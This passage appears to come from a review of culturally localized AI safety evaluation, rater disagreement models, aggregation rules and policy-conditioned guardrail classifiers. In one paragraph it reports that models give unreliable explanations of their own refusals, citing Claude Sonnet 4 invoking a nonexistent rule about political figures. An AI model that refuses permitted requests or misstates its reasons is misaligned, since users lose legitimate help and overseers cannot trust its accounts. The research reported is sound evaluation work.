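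The team judged each answer separately on safety, including whether it encourages something illegal in that country, and on cultural appropriateness. Packing an e-cigarette is unremarkable in most places, but Singapore, Taiwan and India restrict importing or using them, so encouraging someone to pack one there is unsafe. Recommending a clock as a gift is safe, since giving one is physically harmless and legal, but it is inappropriate in a Chinese context because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral.

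The team tested three open-weight models, labelled A, B and C, and used several language models to judge most of the answers. The rate of inappropriate answers was higher than the rate of unsafe ones in all 42 combinations of model, country and language. A developer who checked only for safety would therefore have missed many answers that local people might object to.

The results for Singapore show how much language could matter. In each cell, the first figure is the share of answers judged unsafe, and the second is the share judged inappropriate.

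| Language | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% / 33% | 3% / 17% | 24% / 25% |
| Malay | 3% / 23% | 7% / 27% | 19% / 62% |
| Tamil | 14% / 21% | 19% / 46% | 64% / 100% |

The three rows use translations of the same questions about Singapore, so the country's laws can't explain the differences between them. Poor language skills explain at least some of the differences. Outside English and Traditional Chinese, between 18% and 29% of the models' answers were seriously ungrammatical, and some were gibberish. Model A, however, had lower failure rates in Malay and Tamil than in English.

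Many failures also had more to do with what a model recognized than with its values. In a separate look at three proprietary models, all three mistook poisonous camphor cubes for sugar when a user asked in Tamil whether the cubes were edible. This mistake doesn't reflect a Western norm, or any other norm, about eating camphor.

Parrish and colleagues call their results preliminary. In answers from models that seldom failed, their automated judge missed about two-thirds of the violations that people found. Several scores are fractions such as 7/17 and 5/31, which suggests that some of the 42 combinations were scored on only a few dozen answers. Human raters agreed closely in Bangladesh and Singapore but only moderately in India, Pakistan and Taiwan, so a single verdict for those countries hides some local disagreement. The Singaporean raters worked in Malay and Tamil groups, with no Chinese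 group, although the taboo about clocks is Chinese.

The published examples also don't mention where the user is. If someone asks in English whether to give a clock as a present, "yes" is a sensible answer for most English speakers, and a model can't know that this user has a colleague in Taipei. The team found that adding the location changed the models' answers. Some answers that seem to show a lack of cultural knowledge may therefore occur because the model didn't ask about location.

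### Failures that the standard categories missed

Pluralis tests problems that its local teams had already identified. For *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), Charvi Rastogi, who also led the DIVE study, and her colleagues asked people to find problems themselves. They worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. After workshops on AI safety, hundreds of students wrote prompts for image generators. The students saw 12 images for each prompt, flagged the harmful ones and chose a type of harm from a list. The resulting dataset contains 26,139 prompt-image pairs.

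The list included familiar categories such as stereotypes, hate and sexually explicit content. Students who chose "Other" could describe the problem in their own words, and about 15% of the pairs have such comments. The team analysed the comments from Ghana and India but not Nigeria, which had too few.

Some comments concerned religious rules, as when students objected to images of a Sikh man smoking near the Golden Temple in Amritsar and of people entering a temple in sandals. Other comments concerned customs or omens. A student in Karnataka expected a child greeting an elder respectfully to touch the elder's feet, but the model showed a handshake. In Ghana, students flagged a man waving with his left hand and Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, when custom forbids fishing. None of these images is violent, sexual or hateful, so a classifier that followed AILuminate's categories would be unlikely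 to block them.

Students also reported images that got their culture wrong. One model gave the Hindu goddess Saraswati a guitar instead of a veena, a traditional stringed instrument. When a student asked for "an Ewe surgeon" (the Ewe are a West African people), the model showed a white man operating on a sheep. Blocking more images would not solve this problem, because the student would still not get a picture of an Ewe surgeon.

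Classifiers can also miss unsafe prompts that mix languages. Rastogi and colleagues took prompts that mixed English with other languages and translated them fully into English. Of the prompts that Google's ShieldGemma classifier rated unsafe in English, about 39% had passed as safe in their original form. One described a man serving raw pork in a "masjid". ShieldGemma flagged it only after the word was changed to "mosque", so the original miss evidently reflected a gap in its vocabulary, not a more permissive norm.

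PLACES is good evidence that these failures exist, but it can't show how common they are, because participants were looking for failures and some were paid per prompt. All of them were university students, who are younger and more educated than most people around them. Faculty supervisors checked the submissions, but the team didn't ask a wider sample of local people to rate the same images. So we don't know how many people in Hyderabad would share one participant's objection to an image of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in the city.

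Participants could also be wrong about a rule. One flagged an image of someone chewing gum in Singapore as showing something illegal, but Singapore restricts importing and selling gum, not chewing it. Even when a rule is real, there may be good reason to depict someone breaking it, for instance in a news illustration or a novel. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how models should respond to requests for such depictions.

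### From an answer to the norm behind it

Auditors can show that the country, language or question format affects a model's answer by changing one detail of the request at a time, but it is much harder to find out why. Suppose a model recommends a clock as a gift, despite the Chinese taboo against giving clocks. It may have failed to recognize the object, lacked information about the taboo, treated the user as non-Chinese, or got all three right but given the taboo no weight. Only the last explanation involves a judgement about whose norms to follow.

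To rule out some explanations, researchers could ask the model to name the object, ask separately whether the taboo exists, and then repeat the original question with the user's location added. If the model correctly names the object and confirms the taboo but still recommends the clock to someone in Taipei, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

Asking the model for its reasons is less useful. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable, and Claude Sonnet 4's supposed rule about all political figures is an example. Evidence about what a developer intended has to come from its training data, rater instructions and internal policies. The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a law has influenced a refusal, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

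Auditors also apply their own norms. Under Pluralis's safety rule, an answer fails if it enables something illegal in the user's country, so helping a user in Thailand make a flyer against the king would presumably count as unsafe. The Board considers refusing that request a failure because international human rights law protects political criticism. The two standards are compatible if a model should respect a ban on e-cigarettes but not a ban on criticizing a king. A developer that wants to satisfy both therefore has to decide which local laws its model should follow, and it can't settle that by testing the model's outputs.

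## Classifiers that predict disagreement, and the decision rule they still need

A developer doesn't have to throw away raters' disagreement, whichever norms it follows. Researchers have built classifiers that predict how a pool of raters would vote on a new item, and some that predict how particular raters would vote. Such a classifier might predict that 38% of people would call the comment about the Catholic Church harmful, or predict which people would. The developer would still need a rule for turning that prediction into a decision.

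### From vote shares to individual raters

Bielik Guard uses the simplest method, in which the classifier reads a text and predicts the share of raters who would choose each label.

That share doesn't show who the dissenters are. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that people who have to act on a prediction need to know who disagrees and why. If 38% of raters object to the Church comment, they could be spread across every background or could include nearly every Catholic in the pool.

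*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a classifier that predicts each rater's label separately. It processes a post in layers that all raters share, then passes the result to a small output layer for each rater. It learns from whatever labels exist, so no rater has to label every post. The team tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post.

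To compare the new model with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels, the team took the majority of the model's 18 predicted votes and checked it against the real majority label. The model's F1 score was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for the ordinary classifier. It wrongly flagged fewer posts as hateful but missed more hateful ones. About 59% of the posts it flagged had a hateful majority label, up from 50%, and it found 60% of the hateful posts, down from 69%. On a second dataset, about emotions, it did worse than the ordinary classifier on four of six emotions, possibly because many of the 82 raters had labelled too few examples.

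The spread of the method's predicted votes followed the raters' actual disagreement more closely than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with a wide spread to human moderators. Moderators would also receive some clear cases. For example, every rater labeled the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" hateful, but only 44% of the model's outputs did.

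### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues let the developer choose whose predicted votes count. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model takes a comment, a rater's identification number and characteristics such as race, gender and politics, and predicts that person's rating. Most raters had rated only about 20 comments, so the model also uses ratings from similar people, as film recommendation systems do.

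A moderator then specifies a jury, such as 12 people, six of them women. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one and returns the median of those averages. Each draw fills the six seats with different women, so no single woman represents the whole group.

The jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given the raters' group characteristics but not their IDs was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black raters (off by 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), and jury learning nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62). The model was tested on comments it hadn't seen, but it needs some past ratings from each potential juror.

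The team also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. In these juries, non-White people's share of seats was 2.9 times their share of the original raters, and non-binary people's was 31.5 times. The juries changed 14% of the classifications. This test can't show whether the new classifications were better, because the moderators had changed the standard of correctness itself.

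The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the invented example from the beginning, 20% of group A and 90% of group B call the Church comment unsafe. The average "unsafe" share would be 49% for a 12-person jury with five members from group B, and 55% with six. Replacing one juror would therefore reverse the verdict, so the developer can at least see how much it depends on the choice of jurors.

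### Putting a rater's values into words

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced the identification number with a written description. One language model uses some of a person's past ratings to write a short profile of the values that seem to explain them. For someone who objected to the Church comment, the profile might mention respect for religious institutions. A second model uses the profile to predict how that person would rate a new item.

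The team measured how much a description helps by comparing prediction losses:

*I = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)*

Here *X* is the item, *Y* is the person's rating and *R* is the description of the person given to the model. *H* is the average loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the rating the person chose. If the description doesn't improve the model's predictions, the two losses are equal and *I* is zero.

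The researchers used six datasets, including DICES-990 and one on hate speech, and tested the second model on people whose ratings it had not seen in training. A person's past ratings helped prediction most, as Li and colleagues also found with GPT-4.1. In the four larger datasets, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings. Demographics added little except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor.

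Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups that shared a profile. On DICES-990, two groups captured 60% of the useful information, and eight did about as well as giving each rater a separate profile. The groups worked less well for hate speech, either because people disagree about it in more varied ways or because the method failed to find the right groups.

A rater can read and correct a profile, unlike an identification number. But the profile is also a written guess about the rater's values, and the researchers suggest shared profiles partly to ease privacy concerns.

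### How good the predictions are now

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that compared 15 teams' methods on the same data. The teams predicted people's judgements of irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. They could predict the distribution of votes, each person's label, or both.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets in which people disagree. It then gave the model as many of a rater's past labels as would fit in the prompt and had it predict that rater's next one. Including past labels improved the predictions a lot, while including demographics made almost no difference. The three best systems all predicted individual raters' labels first and combined them to get the distribution, which suggests that modelling individuals works well even for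 a developer who only wants the vote share.

Irony is probably the closest of the four tasks to judging a rude comment. Opt-ICL's predicted vote shares for irony were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for predicting the most common training distribution for every item. It got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label, and no other team beat that guess by a statistically significant margin. Opt-ICL did better on sarcasm, where its average error was 16% of the rating scale, compared with 24% for the simple guess.

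The 2023 competition covered hate speech and misogyny, but the 2025 one had no safety dataset. Every rater in its test data also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues couldn't tell how the systems would handle people who weren't in the training data, who make up nearly all of a real product's users.

A middle course is to model clusters of raters who tend to agree. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), this approach predicted labels better than majority-vote training or a separate model for each rater, and needed less computing power than the separate models.

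### Community Notes

The social network X already uses predicted disagreement to decide which corrections millions of people see. Volunteers in its Community Notes programme write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. If enough contributors "from different points of view" find a note helpful, X publishes it alongside the post, which stays up.

Nobody tells the system what a contributor's point of view is. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, describe a model that infers it from past ratings. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 is helpful and 0 is unhelpful:

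*r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n*

- *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes helpful.
- *i_u* is how generous this user is.
- *f_u* and *f_n* are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- *i_n* is the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can. It serves as the note's score.

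The software chooses the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty was 0.15 for *μ*, *i_u* and *i_n* but only 0.03 for the viewpoint terms. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint terms can therefore account for those ratings with a smaller penalty, and the note's score stays low. The score rises when people on both sides like the note, because viewpoint can't explain that.

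In an invented example, two notes have ten ratings each, every user is at +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale, and *μ* + *i_u* = 0.4 for every user.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from users at +1 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from users at −1 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 90% |
| Note's score, *i_n* | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Shown at a threshold of 0.40 | No | Yes |

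Both notes would have passed Twitter's earlier test, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, respondents found notes chosen by the new model more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. People who saw the selected notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. X has since changed the system, but *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) still uses this model's score to measure helpfulness.

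The published notes seem mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues run the programme at SpaceXAI, but other researchers did both studies. Good evidence about vaccines is available to both sides, so notes may be less accurate on contested political claims.

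Speed has been a weakness. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) describes complaints that notes appear too slowly and says X responded by testing a new scoring method in November 2025. Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have also been able to run AI systems that write notes, although human ratings still determine which notes appear. By September 2026, the number of notes shown each day had grown by 86%. The programme's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, and when it and someone else both proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time. It still often started late, because half the posts in its broadest feed were already more than three hours old when they arrived.

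Most notes never appear. Even among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, only 10.4% were shown. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, effectively the minimum for display, so many fail because too few people rate them rather than because the two sides disagree. Languages with few notes fare worst, and *Community Notes* (2025) reports that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had none rated helpful.

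*Fact-check?* (2026) measured note coverage on 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Of the posts Grok judged false, 25.4% received a critical note and 27.5% of those had one displayed, so about 7% carried a visible correction. About 1.6% of the posts Grok judged true also carried one. Grok can be wrong, and more than a third of the notes shown on "true" posts only added context or corrected details.

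Coverage is low partly because Wojcik and colleagues deliberately preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones. But agreement across viewpoints is a better test of whether a correction is persuasive than of whether an insult does harm. A hate classifier that applied the same caution and blocked only what people on both sides considered harmful would leave up the Church comment, along with any other insult that mainly its targets recognize.

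### When to block

Suppose a classifier gives a probability *p* that an item is harmful. Let C(over) be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless item and C(under) the cost of wrongly allowing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(over), and allowing has an expected cost of *p* × C(under). Blocking is cheaper when

*p* × C(under) > (1 − *p*) × C(over)

which rearranges to

*p* > C(over) / (C(over) + C(under))

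If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the same as majority rule. If wrongly allowing an item is four times as bad as wrongly blocking one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. In the first invented pool, 34% of raters called the Church comment unsafe, so majority rule allows it but the 0.2 threshold blocks it. The 60% cut-off used to test Bielik Guard would make sense if wrongly flagging a text were 1.5 times as bad as missing a violation.

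Better predictions can't supply these costs, which depend on what the application is for.

The formula also requires a probability of harm, and a vote share may not be one. Suppose the comment is either harmful or harmless, and each rater independently gets the answer right 70% of the time. If harmful and harmless were equally likely beforehand, 34 "unsafe" votes out of 100 would put the probability of harm far below 1%. Treating a 34% vote share as a 34% probability therefore requires separate evidence that the two match, such as a check against independently measured outcomes.

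If the raters disagree about values, there may be no right answer to infer from their votes. The formula can then describe a trade-off between people. Allowing the comment harms each of the 34% who object by C(under), and blocking it harms each of the 66% who don't by C(over). This assumes that the harm is equal within each group, that the raters resemble the people affected, and that small losses for many can outweigh a large loss for a few. Someone who believes in a right to criticize religion, or a right not to face abuse, would reject the last assumption.

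*HarmAnalyst*, by Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, makes some of these choices visible. The system lists what someone could do with an answer, whom it might harm or benefit, and how severe, likely and immediate each effect would be. It then combines the effects using adjustable weights. A developer can see which weight changed a verdict, but someone still has to set the weights.

A developer can also refer uncertain items to a person. If the costs are still 1 and 4, and a review costs 0.3 and always gives the right answer, review has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 0.075 and 0.7. For a disagreement about values, "the right answer" would again mean the reviewer's answer.

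### Whose votes count, and for how much

The threshold treats all votes alike, but a developer can also count them by group. The next example uses invented figures for 100 raters in three groups, A, B and C. Group C consists of Catholics. The first three columns show how many people in each group call an item unsafe.

| Item | A (60 people) | B (30) | C (10) | Pooled share | Equal weight per group | Half the weight to C |
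|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Church comment | 12 | 18 | 9 | 39%, allow | 57%, block | 62%, block |
| An insult that few outsiders recognize | 12 | 6 | 9 | 27%, allow | 43%, allow | 55%, block |
| A joke Catholics tell about themselves | 42 | 9 | 2 | 53%, block | 40%, allow | 38%, allow |
| A post supporting same-sex marriage | 6 | 21 | 2 | 29%, allow | 33%, allow | Not applicable |

Here a share above 50% means "block". Under a veto, the system would block an item if most people in any one group called it unsafe, so it would block all four items. The veto protects Catholics from the insult, but it also lets group A block their joke and group B block a political opinion that attacks nobody. Applied to cultural groups, it would block every culturally sensitive item, roughly 10% of the items that Saakyan and colleagues could assess.

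Equal weighting keeps a large group from winning by numbers alone, but the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer divided Catholics into practising and lapsed, and 90% of each group objected to the little-known insult, the average would rise from 43% to 55% and the system would block the insult, even though nobody had changed their mind.

One rule gives extra weight to the people an item targets, on the grounds that they understand the insult best and bear most of the harm. Gordon and colleagues propose a version in which a jury reserves some seats according to the subject of the post. In the table, the rule flags the insult and leaves the joke alone. However, it requires the developer to decide who the target is, and people disagree about whom the Church comment targets. Small samples also become a bigger problem, because each Catholic's vote in this example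 counts nine times as much as anyone else's, so a few unusual recruits could change the outcome.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Some policies break a category into conditions. A rule might define hate as content that targets a protected group and is derogatory, much as OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy did. Suppose three raters apply the rule to the Church comment.

| | Targets a protected group? | Is derogatory? | Is hate? |
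|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Rater 2 thinks "wise up" is blunt but not derogatory, and rater 3 thinks the comment insults an institution rather than a group. Each is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A developer would therefore train its classifier to label the comment as hate if it collected a label for each condition, but as not hate if it asked only for the final verdict.

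Larger panels don't remove the problem. If 60% of people accept each condition and their two answers are unrelated, only 36% accept both.

Legal scholars noticed the pattern in courts. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a version in which three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Majorities find that a valid contract existed and that the defendant's conduct would have breached it, but only one judge finds the defendant liable.

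Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the fault doesn't lie with majority voting alone, a result that *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) credits with starting a field of research. For linked questions like these, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual answers.
- It treats all raters equally.
- It settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.
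- It always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.

A developer therefore has to give something up. Deriving the verdict from the majority's answers on the conditions is consistent but ignores how people voted on the verdict itself. Following a single expert auditor, as OpenAI did when it checked its raters, is also consistent but no longer counts everyone's judgment equally. Sending the item to review leaves the set of answers incomplete.

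Numerical ratings raise related problems. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, study whether group judgements can be consistent, resistant to strategic voting and good at finding the truth. They conclude that the median performs reasonably well, though not perfectly. If five people rate a comment's harm at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the last person can raise the average from 30 to 40 by answering 100 instead of 50, but the median stays at 30. On a yes-or-no question, the median is the majority answer, so it leads to the same contradiction about hate.

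Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that AI developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences and judgements, to decide who gives feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. A more recent survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), describes conditions under which existing training methods provably violate properties that people would want from a fair vote. Developers can use the theory to learn which properties conflict, but it cannot settle the ethical question of whether Catholics' objections should count for more than other people's.

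## Classifiers and chatbots that follow local policies

If each country or community can supply its own rules, a developer doesn't have to combine everyone's judgements into one verdict. People would still disagree about the comment on the Catholic Church, but they would argue over which policy to write, and the classifier would only apply it.

### Two texts in, one verdict out

A policy-conditioned classifier needs no retraining when the rules change, because it reads the policy and the content together each time it runs. In *SingGuard* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Ant Group writes the task as

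*f(x, P) → (y, z, c)*

Here *x* is the content, *P* is the list of rules in force, *y* is the verdict, *z* is an optional explanation and *c* is the name of the broken rule. "Safe" means only that the content breaks none of the rules in *P*, so a death threat counts as safe if *P* covers only pornography. Pork recipes count as unsafe if *P* bans them.

The next example uses two invented policies, loosely based on German and American law.

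| | German policy | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Block denial of the Nazi genocide | Block threats and incitement to imminent violence |
| Rule 2 | Rule 1 does not apply to teaching, research or news reporting | None |
| A post claiming that the Nazis never built gas chambers | Breaks rule 1: block | Breaks no rule: allow |
| A history lesson that quotes the post and refutes it | Rule 2 applies: allow | Breaks no rule: allow |

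A classifier that blocks the post under the American policy must be applying a rule that is not in that policy. The history lesson tests whether the classifier can handle an exception. A classifier that just recognized Holocaust denial and blocked it would get only one of the four verdicts right.

### Three classifiers and their test results

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that interpret a policy written by the developer. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model met this standard for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for a similar model that OpenAI uses internally. This scoring understates the models' accuracy on any single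 policy. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time if its errors were independent.

OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its policy-reading models. These models are also slow and expensive, so the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal model examines. This could undermine localization, because a fast classifier trained only on the company's global rules might never pass on a post that breaks only a local one.

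In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on standard safety data and 40,000 policies. Many of the rules concerned business, such as "Do not give discounts", though one was "Do not discuss religion". They tested the classifier on 543 conversations with rules that did not appear in the training data. The largest DynaGuard model reached an F1 score of 73.1 out of 100, up from 60.7 for the general model it started from. Llama Guard 3, which was trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 13.1, even though the team had added a "Policy Violations" category to its instructions. DynaGuard can therefore apply many unfamiliar rules, but a test based largely on customer service is weak evidence that it could apply a country's hate speech law.

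SingGuard also handles images. Its developers trained it on items paired with several policies and recalculated the correct label for each policy. To test it, they added and removed rules so that the correct verdict for some items differed from the one under the default taxonomy. Each row of the table covers 500 items, and the figures are the share of correct verdicts.

| Default verdict | Correct verdict under the supplied rules | Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | SingGuard, reasoning before it answers |
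|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

SingGuard averaged 74.2%, about ten points higher than the general model. All of the improvement came from catching more violations, and SingGuard was slightly worse at recognizing when the supplied rules allowed something. It was also about 19 points less accurate when the local verdict differed from the default one, whether the local rules were stricter or looser. A country would want its own policy for those cases. For content that only the new rules banned, SingGuard did little better than chance.

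### When the classifier ignores the policy

A correct verdict doesn't prove that a classifier used the policy, because its built-in rules may give the same verdict. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that a conversation broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard's largest model switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. In the invented example, a classifier that failed this test would still block the post after the German rule on genocide denial was deleted.

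Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, switched in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. A model that rarely flags anything could also do well on this test, so DynaGuard's failure is more informative than Qwen's success. The researchers were promoting a rival classifier, but they plausibly argue that specialized training weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about the supplied rules.

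They also changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a newer attempt to tie verdicts to the policy by training on examples that show how changing a rule or an AI agent's behaviour changes the list of violations.

### Exceptions and long policies

Laws contain many exceptions, and *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle them. Its 1,000 conversations cover subjects such as defamation, privacy and sexual content. For each conversation, a model had to list every rule that the chatbot had broken and no others.

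Every conversation came with three policies. The simplest had about 16 rules that a model could judge separately. The second added exceptions and conditions and had about 29 rules. The third had about 33 rules and used invented concepts so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned about safety in training. The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
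|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Some of the decline comes from having more rules to get right. If GPT-5.5 made independent errors at the same rate on every rule, going from 16 rules to 29 would lower its score from 54% to about 33%, close to the actual 35.3%. The same calculation predicts about 18% for gpt-oss-safeguard, but it scored 2.0%, so it evidently had trouble with exceptions and conditions as well as with the length of the policy.

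Checking one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score from 2.0% to 42.3%, but it means running the model about 29 times per conversation. The researchers had also organized the relevant context for each rule in advance. To do the same for a national law, someone would have to work out which exceptions apply to which prohibitions, probably with a lawyer's help.

The models made mistakes like those that could lead a classifier to block the history lesson. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a statement that the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or had denied, for the chatbot's own view. Models also applied exceptions too readily, noticing one phrase that seemed to fit but missing details that ruled the exception out.

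Requiring an exact list of rules is a much stricter test than requiring a single decision to block or allow, and language models wrote the conversations and policies. But an operator who has to tell users which law led to a block needs the correct rule as well as the correct decision.

### The same policy in another language

A government will probably write its policy in its own language. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but only on general knowledge questions in a chat, so the results don't show whether the model would correctly apply a policy written in Arabic or Hindi.

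*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai experiment that combined projects by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, provides more direct evidence about other classifiers. The team wrote 30 questions, each in English and Farsi, that asylum seekers or the officers who interview them might ask a chatbot. Three chatbots answered the questions, and three guardrails then judged every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same meaning.

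An operator might need a custom policy to catch harms that a general taxonomy might miss. For example, advising someone to contact their embassy seems harmless, but it could expose a political refugee to persecution by the government they fled.

| Guardrail | Share of answers with substantially different judgements under the two policies |
|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0–3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10–21% |
| Glider | 36–53% |

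The ranges cover the three chatbots. For FlowJudge and Glider, the team counted score differences of at least two points on a five-point scale. GPT-5-nano gave only true-or-false verdicts, so the team counted any change. FlowJudge's consistency is less impressive than it looks, because it gave nearly everything a high score. Glider sometimes flagged names that didn't appear in the answer, most often when it used the Farsi policy. The team ran FlowJudge and Glider only once, so some of the differences could be random. A government that translates its policy could end up with a noticeably different standard in each language.

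### The label "controversial"

Some operators may prefer a simpler option than writing a full policy. The Qwen Team gave its classifier a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. An operator can treat the label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). If the classifier called the Church comment controversial, a children's service could block it and a debating forum could allow it.

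The "controversial" label mainly records conflicting verdicts from models rather than disagreement between people. The team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and items on which the two models gave conflicting verdicts became "controversial". This method finds items near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which may differ from the items that Catholic and secular readers disagree about. If all the models had learned to miss an insult that only its targets recognize, it would be labelled safe.

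The two modes gave very different results on some English tests of whether a prompt is harmful.

| Test set | Strict mode, F1 | Loose mode, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, from NVIDIA | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

NVIDIA's labels apparently reflect a stricter standard than OpenAI's, so no single mode fits both. The reported average of 90.0 across seven such tests uses the better mode for each. Either mode alone would have averaged about 86, slightly below the best rival's 87.0. An operator in a new country wouldn't know which mode to choose without labels from local people.

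*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing system, objects that Qwen3Guard's two modes can't vary by category. Its own system lets an operator choose the categories and set the sensitivity for each request. Because Qwen3Guard also names the category, an operator could partly work around the problem by blocking controversial sexual content and allowing controversial political content. But Qwen3Guard puts hate speech, insults and defamation in the same category, so neither mode could reproduce the German policy, which bans one kind of false claim and allows most others.

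### OpenAI's rules for local versions

A company can also localize the chatbot itself. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) describes OpenAI's approach. Some limits apply wherever OpenAI deploys its models, including in projects with governments. It will not allow the models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

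OpenAI makes further commitments for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must state in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify any information it adds.

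A Korean version could therefore discuss the disputed Dokdo islands in a different tone from a Japanese version, but it couldn't leave out the other country's claim just because local users preferred it. Legal requirements are harder to reconcile with the rule on facts. If a law prohibited any mention of the other claim, the answer would no longer be balanced, and the notice would only alert the user to the omission.

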